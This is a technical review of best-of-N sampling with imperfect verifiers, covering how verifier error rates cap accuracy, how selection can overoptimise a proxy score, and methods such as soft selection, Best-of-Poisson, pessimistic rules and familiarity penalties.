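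The size of the effect varied widely between models. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of wrong programs among those that passed climbed steeply with the number of attempts. For the Code Llama and Command models it climbed slowly, so many more attempts were worthwhile when a wrong answer did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues found no explanation for this difference. They also had no evidence about how much harm a wrong answer does in any particular use, so their finding that the best N is often below ten depends on an amount that developers have to estimate.

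*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics, where developers use repeated sampling to collect solutions for training. Human experts re-examined solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted, and found that a higher share were wrong on problems that had needed more attempts. For example, if a verifier accepts every correct solution and 1% of wrong ones, and one attempt in ten passes, then about 9% of the passing solutions are wrong. If only one attempt in 50 passes, about half are wrong. Language-model judges also re-examined the accepted solutions, but missed some of the errors the experts found.

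### How far selection fell short on MATH

Iyengar's 2026 paper turns the formula into a planning method called SPLIT. A developer first draws a small pilot, typically 8 to 64 outputs per task, and labels which are correct. SPLIT uses the pilot to estimate how task difficulty varies, how often different generators fail on the same tasks, and how often the verifier errs. It then predicts the success of each combination of generator, number of samples and amount of checking that fits the budget, and picks the best. On tasks outside the pilot, its choices came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best combination in hindsight. Every fixed rule Iyengar tried, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

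In the MATH gap described earlier, the most common answer was right about 43% of the time and coverage was 98%. Both figures rest on 10,000 answers per problem, so there is little doubt about either. But the answers came from Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model. Zhao and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, from the same year, solved 85% of a 500-problem MATH set with a single answer, which left at most 15 points for better selection to gain. The gap for current models may be very different.

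Voting also has a ceiling, which is the share of problems where the generator's most probable answer is correct, so the 43% does not measure a/s. Iyengar produced the accept-or-reject curves on MATH by simulating a verifier with chosen error rates. The curves level off as the formula predicts, which confirms the arithmetic but does not show how real verifiers behave.

Evidence from real tests is more mixed. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs written for CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, using the public tests as the verifier and the full tests as the ground truth. The public tests accepted no wrong programs on most problems, but accepted many on a few. The generators never solved most of the problems, so coverage limited success more than the verifier did. SPLIT predicted success at large N only 0.6 points more accurately than a power law, which never levels off. With the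 simulated verifier, where false acceptances were common, its advantage was 5.7 points. A ceiling exists whenever f is above zero, but a developer with good tests and hard problems may never get close to it.

Stopping at the first accepted output saves computation whether or not the success rate is near its ceiling. On CodeContests, it gave the same success rate with 5% to 25% less computation. Using the saved computation on unsolved tasks raised the success rate by about half a percentage point.

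### When a stricter threshold can replace a second check

Many verifiers return a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which an output passes. A higher threshold lowers both f and t. Plotting t against f for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows all the trade-offs available with that verifier.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that this curve and the generator's accuracy together determine how well selection works on a given question. For the accept-or-reject form the reason is easy to see. The ceiling depends on the verifier only through t/f, which is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the chosen point on the curve. If the curve is concave, meaning that it rises steeply at first and then flattens, each move to a stricter threshold makes that line steeper and raises the ceiling. As the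 threshold approaches its maximum, t/f approaches the slope of the curve at the origin. Writing m for that slope, the highest accuracy the verifier can deliver is

pm / (pm + 1 − p).

Dorner and colleagues show that highest-score selection approaches the same limit as N grows.

In the two-check example, t/f is 81 and the ceiling is 97.2%. A single scored verifier could match that ceiling if one of its thresholds accepted, for example, 40.5% of correct outputs and 0.5% of wrong ones. This stricter threshold would replace the second check, but finding an output that passes would take eight draws on average, compared with four for the two checks.

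Raising the threshold cannot remove wrong outputs that receive the highest possible score. Suppose a judge has a concave ROC curve and gives full marks to 60% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones. At best, it accepts correct outputs at 12 times the rate of wrong ones, so if the generator is right 30% of the time, the accuracy of the selected outputs cannot exceed about 84%. Exceeding that limit requires a new check that rejects wrong outputs that received full marks. If the curve is not concave, the result can be worse, because raising the threshold may remove correct outputs faster than wrong ones. Ordinary pass-or-fail tests have no threshold to adjust.

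Stricter thresholds also need enough draws to choose from. Iyengar studied an AI agent's attempts to fix 492 real software issues, using a language model to estimate the probability that each fix was correct. With one attempt per issue, rejecting fixes that scored below 0.5 cut the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%. SPLIT recommended no threshold for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

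Dorner and colleagues also prove that accuracy at small N gives little information about accuracy at large N. Accuracy at small N depends on the part of the ROC curve where the verifier accepts nearly everything, and accuracy at large N depends on the part where it accepts almost nothing. A verifier can be good in one region and poor in the other. Even if the curve is concave, accuracy that rises at small N may then stop improving or may eventually reach 100%. In their experiments, several verifiers gave nearly identical accuracy on one GSM8K question up to N = 3 and then diverged. Over the whole GSM8K test set, the 4-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 were equally good verifiers at small N, but a clear gap opened at larger N. A developer who compares verifiers on a few samples per question could easily choose the one with the lower ceiling.

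Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, reach the same ceiling from a different direction. They treat selection as moving the generator's distribution of outputs towards a better one, with a cap on how far it may move. Performance is measured as a shortfall from the best result possible under that cap. With a tight cap, loosening it can increase the shortfall even while accuracy improves, because the best possible result improves faster. Once the cap is loose enough, the shortfall stops changing and equals

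(1 − p) × (1 − (p/s)(t − f)).

Replacing s with pt + (1 − p)f reduces this expression to 1 − a/s, the share of wrong outputs among those accepted. In tests with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, the measured shortfall followed the theoretical curve and flattened where predicted.

Mukherjee and colleagues describe the final level as set by t − f, a standard measure of a test's accuracy called Youden's index. That description can mislead, because the acceptance rate s also matters. In the worked example, t − f is 0.8 for both the single check (0.9 − 0.1) and the pair (0.81 − 0.01), yet their ceilings are 79.4% and 97.2%, so a developer could not use Youden's index to choose between them.

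### The reply that better tests raise the ceiling

People who favour more checks can accept this argument and reply that the verifier can be improved. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* distinguishes repeating independent checks on one answer, which makes the verifier more reliable, from drawing different answers, which is search and leaves the verifier unchanged. Stroebl and colleagues' ceiling applies to search, and they also conclude that building more accurate verifiers is important.

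Programming offers the clearest examples of a ceiling that a developer can raise. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a verifier that searches for inputs on which candidate programs behave differently. One program, written for a puzzle about removing pairs of neighbouring numbers, passed all the benchmark's tests before a generated input showed it was wrong. Developers can lower a test suite's false-accept rate by adding such inputs. They can use the method on new problems because finding the inputs does not require knowing the correct output.

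Judges can improve too. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that a finer scoring scale, repeated evaluation and splitting the judgement into separate criteria each made a language-model verifier more accurate, and that best-of-N selection improved as a result. The tasks were long and involved tools, code, robotics and medical decisions. *T1* (2025), which gives small models tools for checking their work, analyses a simple case in which the generator is right half the time. It proves that if a verifier rejects more wrong outputs and still accepts as many correct ones, success improves at every N from 2 upwards. Real checks seldom reject more wrong outputs without also rejecting more correct ones, which is why the pair of checks in the worked example did not improve success until N = 4.

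This reply concedes that the gains come from the verifier. With any given verifier, drawing more outputs cannot raise accuracy above that verifier's precision. Relying on better verifiers also makes progress hardest on tasks the generator rarely gets right, where repeated sampling seems most useful. If only 1% of outputs are correct, the ceiling is 8% with one check from the example, 45% with two, 88% with three and 98.5% with four. To reach 98.5%, the four checks together must accept no more than one wrong output in 10,000, which they will do only if each one catches errors that the others miss.

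## The case for limiting selection instead of adding checks

A developer who cannot find another check that catches new errors can keep the same verifier and select less aggressively. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-N selection to an auction. Bidders each estimate what an item is worth, and the winner is often someone who estimated too high, which economists call the winner's curse. Similarly, the highest-scoring output is likely to have a score that overstates its quality, and the risk grows with N.

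Better verifiers reduce the overstatement, but any fixed verifier still overrates some outputs. *From Curiosity to Caution* adds that examples of good answers are fairly easy to collect, but nobody can list every way a bad answer might earn a high score. Supporters of this position therefore limit how much selection can rely on the scores, which they can do without knowing which outputs are overrated.

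### Choosing N from labelled outputs

The simplest limit is a smaller N. To find the best value, a developer draws a large batch of outputs, scores them with the proxy, and has people or a trusted test label their true quality. Sorting the batch by proxy score gives each output a percentile, u, between 0 and 1. The percentile of the highest-scoring of N draws has density N·u^(N−1), so averaging the labels with these weights estimates the true quality of the selected output. The developer can use the same batch to compare estimates for different values of N.

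HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, finds the N at which true quality stops rising. Writing r(u) for the average true quality of outputs at percentile u, it solves

∫₀¹ r(u) (1 + N log u) u^(N−1) du = 0.

The term 1 + N log u is negative for low percentiles and positive for high ones, because raising N moves weight from low percentiles to high ones. At the solution, the quality lost from the low percentiles equals the quality gained from the high ones.

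In Khalaf and colleagues' toy example, true quality is highest for outputs at about the 92nd percentile of the proxy and falls to zero at the top. On a scale where the best output scores 1, the selected output's average true quality is 0.19 at N = 1. It peaks at 0.68 when N is 12 or 13, then drops to 0.32 at N = 80 and 0.03 at N = 1,000.

The labels have to cover the outputs that best-of-N would select. At N = 500, the top 0.2% of outputs by score carry 63% of the weight in the estimate. A batch of 1,000 labelled outputs has only two in that range, so the estimate would depend mostly on two labels. Labelling more of the highest-scoring outputs helps. Other rules use the upper tail of the scores to estimate a stopping point.

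### When true quality has a single turning point

HedgeTune's search is reliable only if true quality has one peak. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that if true quality is bounded, it changes direction at most once as N grows, however it relates to the proxy. True quality can therefore rise, fall, rise then fall, or fall then rise, which are the same four patterns that Yano and colleagues list.

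The theorem as stated is too broad. Suppose that the correct outputs are exactly those between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy and those above the 99th. Best-of-N selection then succeeds with probability

0.9^N − 0.5^N + 1 − 0.99^N.

This is 41% at N = 1, 63% at N = 3, 29% at N = 25, 63% at N = 100 and over 99% at N = 500, so the curve rises, falls and then rises again. A developer who stopped at the first peak would miss the much larger gains at higher N.

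The conclusion does hold if r(u) turns at most once, for example if true quality rises with the proxy up to some percentile and then falls. This is because a larger N always shifts weight towards higher percentiles, and averaging with such weights cannot add turning points. Many proxies may behave this way, but confirming it requires labels across the whole range of scores.

### Softening the choice

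*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced a rule that keeps all N draws but makes the final choice partly random. The system submits an output with score s with probability proportional to e^(s/T), where T is a temperature that the developer sets. As T approaches zero, the rule becomes plain best-of-N selection. At a very high T, it picks at random among the candidates, which is no better than a single draw. (Later papers use 1/T as the setting, so in those papers a larger value means harder selection.)

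Suppose a system draws three candidates and a judge scores them out of 10. The correct answer scores 8, one wrong answer scores 2, and the other wrong answer gets an inflated 9. The table compares the chance of submitting the correct answer under these scores with the chance under an accurate judge, which lowers the 9 to a 5.

| Temperature | Inflated score (8, 9, 2) | Accurate score (8, 5, 2) |
|---|---|---|
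| Near 0 (plain best-of-N) | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 27% | 95% |
| 2 | 37% | 79% |
| 4 | 40% | 59% |
| Very high (random choice) | 33% | 33% |

A temperature of 1 lowers the chance of submitting the correct answer by five percentage points when the judge is right and raises it by 27 when the judge is wrong. It therefore beats plain selection if more than about 16% of tasks contain an inflated answer like this one. A temperature of 4 is worthwhile only if about half of them do. With softening, the inflated answer is more likely to be submitted than the correct one at any temperature. If a second check rejected the inflated answer, plain selection would submit the correct one every time.

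Softening also stops selection pressure from growing without limit. With T fixed, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that as N grows, the submitted outputs approach a fixed "tilted" distribution, in which the generator's original probability for each output is multiplied by e^(s/T) and rescaled. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, give a bound on the KL divergence for scores between 0 and 1:

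KL ≤ log( N / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−1/T)) ).

This never exceeds 1/T, however large N becomes. At T = 0.5 the limit is 2 nats, compared with 5.9 nats for plain selection at N = 1,000.

Aminian and colleagues also bound the regret, which is the gap in true quality between the best possible output and the average submitted one. They first convert both the proxy and true quality to percentiles. Let C_proxy be 1 divided by the chance that a single draw has the highest possible proxy score, and let C_true be the same for true quality. The regret is then at most

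E_T (√C_proxy + √C_true) + √(2 log(1 + (C_proxy − 1)/N)) + T log C_true.

The first term comes from the verifier's errors, the second from drawing too few outputs, and the third from softening. E_T measures the typical size of the verifier's errors and gives large errors more weight as T falls. For plain selection, T is zero, so the third term disappears, but E_T becomes the largest error on any output. Softening therefore lowers the bound when a few errors are much larger than the rest, and raises it when the verifier makes no errors.

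These comparisons are between upper limits, so they do not prove that one rule performs better. The limits can also be very loose. If the generator produces a top output once in 10,000 draws by either measure, the two square roots add up to 200. An E_T of 0.005 then makes the first term 1, which is as large as the whole quality scale.

Aminian and colleagues tested the rule with OLMo 2 1B, a small open generator, on prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. They used a language-model judge's harmlessness score as the stand-in for true quality and raised N as high as 256. With Beaver, a weak reward model, plain selection got worse at large N, and softening reduced the decline. Scores with Beaver stayed between roughly 0.48 and 0.52 at every temperature, but with the stronger ArmoRM they ranged from about 0.5 to 0.85. In this test, replacing the verifier could raise scores far more than adjusting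 the temperature.

### Best-of-Poisson

Soft selection has two settings, N and T, which makes it harder to tune. Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which has only one, μ. For each task, the system draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, generates that many outputs and submits the highest-scoring one. With μ = 9, it generates ten outputs on average.

The randomness brings the output distribution close to the tilted distribution, which achieves the highest average proxy score for a given KL divergence. After converting scores to percentiles, Khalaf and colleagues calculated that Best-of-Poisson needs at most 0.007 nats more KL divergence than this optimum to reach the same average score. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same target distribution, so a developer can use Best-of-Poisson to try different penalty strengths without retraining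 the generator. However, Best-of-Poisson is nearly optimal for the proxy score, not for true quality, which can still peak and fall as μ grows. A developer therefore has to use labelled outputs to choose μ, as with N.

Khalaf and colleagues compared all three rules in two experiments. In the first, they generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and made the proxy match true quality except among the top-scoring summaries, where they reversed the order. They tested N up to 1,000. Once N reached around 50, soft selection with the best temperature gave about 10% higher true quality than plain selection, even when only the top 5% was reversed.

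The second experiment followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues and used the 12,600 responses per prompt that Coste and colleagues released. The proxies were 44-million-parameter reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with and without 25% of the labels flipped. When plain selection overoptimised, limiting N or μ stopped selection at peak quality, and soft selection with a tuned temperature reached the peak without a later decline. When a proxy was misleading at every N, ignoring it and submitting a random draw worked best. In these tests, tuning mainly prevented losses and did little to raise the best quality that plain selection could reach.

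### Pessimism about unlikely outputs

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines how much any selection rule can achieve with an imperfect reward model. It measures the model's error, e, as the root-mean-square difference between proxy and true quality on the generator's ordinary outputs. Even when e is small, the reward model can still make large errors on rare outputs, and hard selection makes those outputs common.

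To measure that danger, take how many times likelier selection has made each output and average this over the submitted outputs. Huang and colleagues call the result, C, a coverage coefficient, though it is unrelated to the chance that one of N outputs is correct. By a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz), the average proxy score of the submitted outputs can overstate their true quality by at most

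√C × e.

For plain best-of-N selection, C is N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2. If e is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the possible overstatement is 0.23 at N = 10 and covers the whole scale at N = 200. Huang and colleagues also prove that any rule that relies only on the generator's outputs, their probabilities and their scores will in some cases fall short of a better distribution by at least a quarter of √C × e, however much computation it uses. Here C is measured for that better distribution.

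Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, subtracts a penalty proportional to C from the average proxy score and looks for the distribution that maximises the result. The solution makes an output with score s more or less likely by a factor of

(s − c)/b if s is above a cut-off c, and zero otherwise,

where b sets the strength of the penalty and c makes the new probabilities add up to one. The system applies this by rejection sampling, which accepts each candidate with a probability proportional to its factor. Because the factor grows in a straight line, a very high score earns much less extra weight than it does under soft selection. In the example with scores of 8, 9 and 2, a cut-off of 2 gives weights of 6, 7 and 0 and a 46% chance of submitting the correct answer, which no temperature can match. The cost is similar, though. With the same b and the accurate scores, the chance is 56%, slightly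 below the 59% at a temperature of 4.

Huang and colleagues prove that with the right penalty, their method achieves the best guarantee possible in their framework, up to constant factors. They also prove that it avoids overoptimisation beyond a point set by the penalty, however large N gets. Plain selection with an ideal N achieves the best guarantee only if the better distribution makes no single output too many times likelier than the generator does, which is a stricter condition. Increasing N past a critical value can also make plain selection perform worse.

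The experiments covered several tasks, generators and reward models. On GSM8K with the OASST reward model, plain selection improved and then declined as N grew for several generators, while the pessimistic rule did not decline and in some cases beat plain selection's best result. *From Curiosity to Caution*, which shares Block as an author, describes the pessimistic rule as too conservative in practice and says it struggled to beat plain selection with a well-chosen N in most settings. The rule needs no labels to run, but the right penalty depends on the verifier's error and on how rare good outputs are, which the developer usually does not know.

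### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

The penalty in Huang and colleagues' method treats all departures from the generator's usual outputs alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. *From Curiosity to Caution* proposes adjusting the score of each output instead. Its method, called caution, adapts a technique from reinforcement learning that rewards an agent for visiting unfamiliar states, and reverses it to penalise unfamiliar outputs. It works as follows:

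1. Run the reward model on the generator's ordinary responses to a set of prompts, and record its internal activations at an intermediate layer.
2. Train a second, smaller network to predict those activations from the same prompts and responses.
3. At selection time, measure the second network's prediction error on each candidate. A large error suggests that the candidate is unlike the training responses.
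4. Subtract a multiple of this error from the reward model's score, and submit the candidate with the highest result.

Training needs prompts but no labels of true quality. Measuring the error takes about as much compute as scoring the output with the reward model, and the system can do both at once.

The researchers tested caution with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator and OASST as the reward model, for N from 1 to 512. They trained the second network only on GSM8K prompts but also used it on the harder MATH-500 problems and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by accuracy at N = 512.

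| Score used for selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution beat the best plain result by about three points and nearly removed the decline. On the other two benchmarks, choosing the most familiar output worked better than combining familiarity with the reward model's score. The reward model was so poor on those tasks that the results are little evidence of how caution would work with a good one.

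Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first among 1,000 responses even though it lacked the required answer format, and caution moved it to 996th. In another, caution moved a short, correct and properly formatted response from 976th to first. A simple format check might have caught some of the same errors, but the researchers did not test one.

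The design of the second network affects how well the method selects. A more accurate predictor gave worse selection, apparently because it also predicted activations well on unfamiliar outputs. Replacing the reward model's activations with those of a random network removed most of the benefit, and accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. The weight of the penalty also mattered on GSM8K, where accuracy at N = 512 was 72.5% with a weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with 0.8. *From Curiosity to Caution* reports that caution resisted overoptimisation better than soft, Poisson and pessimistic selection, and that combining it with them gave about the same stability as caution alone.

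The paper also proves that caution beats plain selection in a simplified model. Outputs are points drawn from a normal distribution, true quality depends on a few of their features, and the reward model's errors depend only on the others. If the errors vary as much as true quality does, plain selection gets about 71% of the quality of the best candidate at every N, while caution's share approaches 100% as N grows. But in this model the average true quality from plain selection keeps rising with N, so the theorem doesn't explain the decline seen in the experiments.

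### What weaker selection gives up

Limiting selection loses the most accuracy when the verifier is good. Weaver's accuracy was still rising at N = 1,024, so a developer who stopped at ten or twenty draws would have missed those gains. Softening selection can lose just as much in a large pool. In the AIME example from Zhao and colleagues, one correct solution scored 0.98 and 124 wrong ones scored 0.36 or less, so plain selection submits the correct one. If those wrong solutions all scored 0.36, soft selection at a temperature of 0.2 would submit the correct one at most 15% of the time, because the wrong solutions' small chances add up. A familiarity penalty could also reject an original but correct solution.

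Finding a setting that avoids these losses requires some access to true quality, which Khalaf and colleagues call a main limitation of their approach. They suggest that a stronger reward model or a language-model judge could provide quality labels, but that model's errors would then affect the setting. A developer with such a model could also run it on the few highest-scoring candidates for each task, which would be another check. Even a well-chosen setting is a compromise, because the same N or temperature applies to tasks where the verifier is reliable and tasks where it is not.

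People who favour limiting selection can reply that a limit needs tuning only once, whereas an extra judge has to run on every task. The developer also needs labels to measure the checks' error rates and find out whether they fail together. More importantly, a larger N will still select for whatever errors remain after checks are added. Huang and colleagues' guarantee limits the damage without requiring anyone to identify those errors first. This is a convincing reason to keep some limit on selection, but the same theory also supports improving verifiers, since halving e halves the unavoidable shortfall.

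The two approaches also overlap. Caution's familiarity score is a second check, but it measures how far to trust the first check rather than whether the answer is right. Cautious rules for ensembles likewise combine extra reward models with weaker selection. A developer could add checks and then limit selection on the combined score.

None of these papers compares limiting selection with adding checks at equal compute. They mostly compare their methods with plain best-of-N using the same reward model and N. *From Curiosity to Caution* does not test an ensemble. A fair test would give each approach the same budget for generating outputs, scoring them and labelling data, and would include both strong and weak verifiers. The current evidence supports limiting selection when a verifier is known to be poor and hard to improve, but does not show that limiting selection is a better use of resources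 than adding another check.

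## Whether true quality levels off or falls as N grows

Limiting selection matters more when true quality falls as N grows than when it only levels off. Quality can fall in the highest-score form, where extra draws then make the answers worse. On a single task in the accept-or-reject form, it levels off, so extra draws waste computation but do no harm.

### A contest between two maximum scores

Suppose each output is either correct, with probability p, or wrong. Among N draws, about pN are correct and (1 − p)N are wrong. Selecting the highest-scoring output succeeds if the highest score among the correct outputs exceeds the highest score among the wrong ones. Both maximum scores rise with N, and for large enough N the selected output comes from the group whose maximum rises faster.

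Yano and colleagues analyse this contest with extreme value theory, which describes the largest of many random draws. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the largest of n scores is roughly

μ + σ√(2 log n).

The mean adds the same amount at every N, but the contribution of the spread keeps growing as N increases, so a wider spread becomes more important relative to a higher mean.

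The start of the curve depends on q, the probability that a random correct output scores higher than a random wrong one. With two draws, selection succeeds if both outputs are correct, or if only one is and it has the higher score. Going from one draw to two changes the success rate by

p² + 2p(1 − p)q − p = p(1 − p)(2q − 1),

which is positive whenever q is above 1/2. Combining the start of the curve with its end gives the four patterns.

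| | Correct outputs dominate the upper tail | Wrong outputs dominate the upper tail |
|---|---|---|
| q above 1/2 | Steady rise towards 100% | Rise, then fall towards zero |
| q below 1/2 | Dip, then rise towards 100% | Steady fall towards zero |

For normally distributed scores, q is above 1/2 when correct outputs have the higher mean. The class with the larger standard deviation dominates the upper tail, or the class with the higher mean if the standard deviations are equal. As N grows, the success rate approaches a limit strictly between zero and 100% only if the two distributions are identical, in which case the scores carry no information about correctness. The table describes typical curves, but a curve can change direction more often at intermediate N, as in the earlier example with two separate bands of correct outputs.

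Even when selection almost always picks a correct output at large enough N, the probability of failure can fall slowly. With a perfect verifier, doubling N squares that probability. If correct and wrong outputs have the same mean score but the standard deviation is 20% larger for correct ones, the probability of failure shrinks roughly as N^(−0.44), so halving it takes almost five times as many draws.

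### Where a rise turns into a fall

With normal scores, success rises and then falls if correct outputs score higher on average but wrong ones vary more. Yano and colleagues estimate where the wrong outputs catch up by setting the two maximum scores equal, which gives

N* = exp( gap² / (2 × spread difference²) ).

The gap is the difference between the two means, and the spread difference is the difference between the two standard deviations. With a gap of 1 and a spread difference of 0.3, N* is about 259. Doubling the gap would raise N* to about 4.5 billion, so a modest improvement in a verifier can move the crossover beyond any realistic N.

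Yano and colleagues report that N* agreed well with the best N in simulations, but they define it as a rough scale, not the exact optimum, and it can be much too high. Suppose that half of the outputs are correct and that the standard deviations are 1 for correct outputs and 1.3 for wrong ones. Success then peaks at about 71% near N = 15, falls to 64% at N = 259, and drops below the 50% of a single draw after about N = 3,000. The peak comes early because an extra draw lowers success as soon as the newly selected outputs are correct less often than the ones they replace, which happens while most selected outputs are still correct.

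### Precision at the top of the score range

These success rates come from a formula in Iyengar's paper that works for any continuous distribution of scores. A correct output with score y wins if the other N − 1 outputs all score lower. Writing H(y) for the probability that a random output scores below y, the success rate is

N × p × the average of H(y)^(N−1) over correct outputs.

As N grows, the winning score moves towards the top of the range. Iyengar proves that the success rate approaches the precision at the top, which is the share of the highest-scoring outputs that are correct. Dorner and colleagues reached the same limit using the ROC curve.

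Suppose half of all outputs are correct and a judge grades each one A, B or C. It gives A to 30% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones, and B to 60% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones. Picking at random among the outputs with the highest grade succeeds 66% of the time at N = 4, but the rate gradually falls to 60% as N grows, because only 60% of the outputs graded A are correct. True quality can therefore fall for a while and then level off well above zero. Treating A and B as the same grade would bring success close to 75%.

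Capping the score has a similar effect in the example with normal scores. If the system treats every output in the top 10% as tied, success levels off at 72% and never falls as N grows. This is slightly higher than the best success rate that highest-score selection reaches at any N.

The highest-scoring outputs are better than the average accepted output on some tasks and worse on others. Iyengar applied the combined Weaver score of Saad-Falcon and colleagues to answers from Llama 3.1 70B. On MATH-500, choosing the highest-scoring answer succeeded 86% to 93% of the time as N went from 4 to 64, compared with about 81% for accept-or-reject selection with language-model judges. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, it succeeded about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single call to a judge.

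### How averaging more scores changes the crossover

Yano and colleagues analyse one score at a time. The effect of averaging several follows from their formula, though the calculation below is not in their paper. Suppose that a developer averages m scores, each with the same means and standard deviations as the first, and that the scores' errors are independent among correct outputs and among wrong ones. Averaging leaves the gap unchanged and divides both standard deviations by √m. The spread difference shrinks by the same factor, so the exponent in the formula grows m times and the crossover moves from N* to

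(N*)^m.

In the example, averaging two scores moves the crossover from 259 to about 67,000. Success changes as follows.

| N | One score | Average of two scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 15 | 71% | 83% |
| 65 | 69% | 84% |
| 259 | 64% | 83% |
| 67,000 | 30% | 66% |

The second score raises peak success from 71% to 84%, but the best N moves only from about 15 to about 65, much less than expected from the change in N*. Success still falls after the peak because the wrong outputs have the larger standard deviation even after both are divided by the same number.

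If any two scores' errors have a correlation r, the same in both classes, averaging multiplies each variance by (1 + (m − 1)r)/m instead of 1/m. The crossover is then

(N*)^(m / (1 + (m − 1)r)),

and it can never exceed (N*)^(1/r), however many scores the developer adds. At r = 0.5, two scores raise it from 259 to about 1,650 and five raise it to about 10,500. An unlimited number of scores would be worth exactly two independent ones.

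Averaging scores can make selection worse if their errors are more correlated among wrong outputs than among correct ones. Suppose that two scores' errors have a correlation of 0.5 among wrong outputs and zero among correct ones. Averaging then narrows the spread of scores more for correct outputs than for wrong ones, and N* drops from 259 to about 17. Averaging raises the success rate from 61% to 64% at N = 2, but lowers it from 64% to 45% at N = 259.

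In this model, averaging similar scores delays the fall in true quality but does not prevent it. This result depends on normal distributions, equally good scores and a plain average. To prevent the fall, a developer would have to ensure that wrong outputs' scores vary no more than correct outputs' scores, while correct outputs still score higher on average. A check that gives low scores to the outputs that the first score overrates could do this by cutting off the upper tail of the wrong outputs' scores.

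### Tests on real reward models

Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a generator, covering mathematics, formal proofs and code. They used six reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark mentioned earlier. In about 71% of cases, correct answers had a higher mean score but wrong answers had a larger spread of scores, which is the condition for true quality to rise and then fall as N grows.

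When the condition is met, the N at which true quality starts to fall can still vary widely. Putting the paper's average figures into the formula gives a crossover near N = 20 for the reward model RAMO on grade-school problems. For Skywork's smallest model on Pythia-12B's answers to MATH problems, the two spreads are so close that the crossover exceeds 10^25. These estimates are crude because they use averages over many problems.

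Overall accuracy kept rising up to N = 8,192 for the four reward models in the paper's detailed results. It fell only in the subset of cases the researchers classed as reward hacking, which they define as accuracy rising and then falling. The last column shows the results with their early-stopping rule applied.

| Reward model | All cases, N = 32 | All cases, N = 8,192 | Hacking cases, N = 32 | Hacking cases, N = 8,192 | Hacking cases with early stopping |
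|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% | 7.9% |
| Skywork 4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% | 20.0% |
| Skywork 8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (RB2) | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% |

Average quality can therefore rise with N while quality falls severely on some problems. A developer who looked only at the average would keep raising N, making the system steadily worse on the problems where the verifier is most misleading.

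The stopping rule is meant to detect those problems without labels. As scores arrive for a task, the system fits a mixture of two normal distributions to them. It treats the group with the higher mean as correct and the other as wrong, and puts the estimated means and spreads into the formula for N*. It stops once it has drawn at least N* outputs, provided the group with the lower mean has the larger spread and N is at least 32. The minimum of 32 is needed because the approximation is poor for very small samples.

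At N = 8,192, the rule saved 21% to 32% of the computation, and overall accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. In the hacking cases, it recovered only part of the loss. This is to be expected from the worked example, since N* can come long after the peak.

The rule also mislabelled the two groups in the 11% of cases where wrong answers had the higher mean score. This does harm only if correct answers also have the larger spread, because the system then stops during a dip that would have turned into a rise. Such cases made up 1.4% of the total. Requiring the two means to differ by at least 1 would cut them to 0.4%, but the rule would then apply to 57% of cases instead of 71%. Yano and colleagues do not resolve how to handle scores that do not form two groups.

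### Errors with heavy tails

For tasks such as writing a summary, quality is a matter of degree. A common model treats the proxy score as true quality plus an error, and the outcome depends on how often extreme errors occur. If the error is light-tailed, as in a normal distribution, extreme values are so rare that a very high score most likely comes from good quality combined with a moderate overestimate. If the error is heavy-tailed, huge values occur often enough that a very high score most likely comes from a huge overestimate and depends little on quality.

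El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out several cases in which the error is independent of true quality:

- With normal quality and normal error, quality keeps rising, though among the top-scoring outputs the score says less and less about which are better.
- With quality spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an exponential error, quality levels off. If the error averages 0.1, the level is about 0.90.
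- With the same quality and a power-law error, which has a heavy tail, quality rises and then falls back to that of a random draw.
- If quality and error both follow power laws, the one with the heavier tail wins.

A strong overall correlation between proxy and quality does not rule out the third case. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with heavy-tailed errors and a correlation of 0.99, selecting more strictly than the top 14%, roughly the best of seven draws, can be counterproductive. However, when quality also followed a power law in their simulations, the decline began only after far stronger selection.

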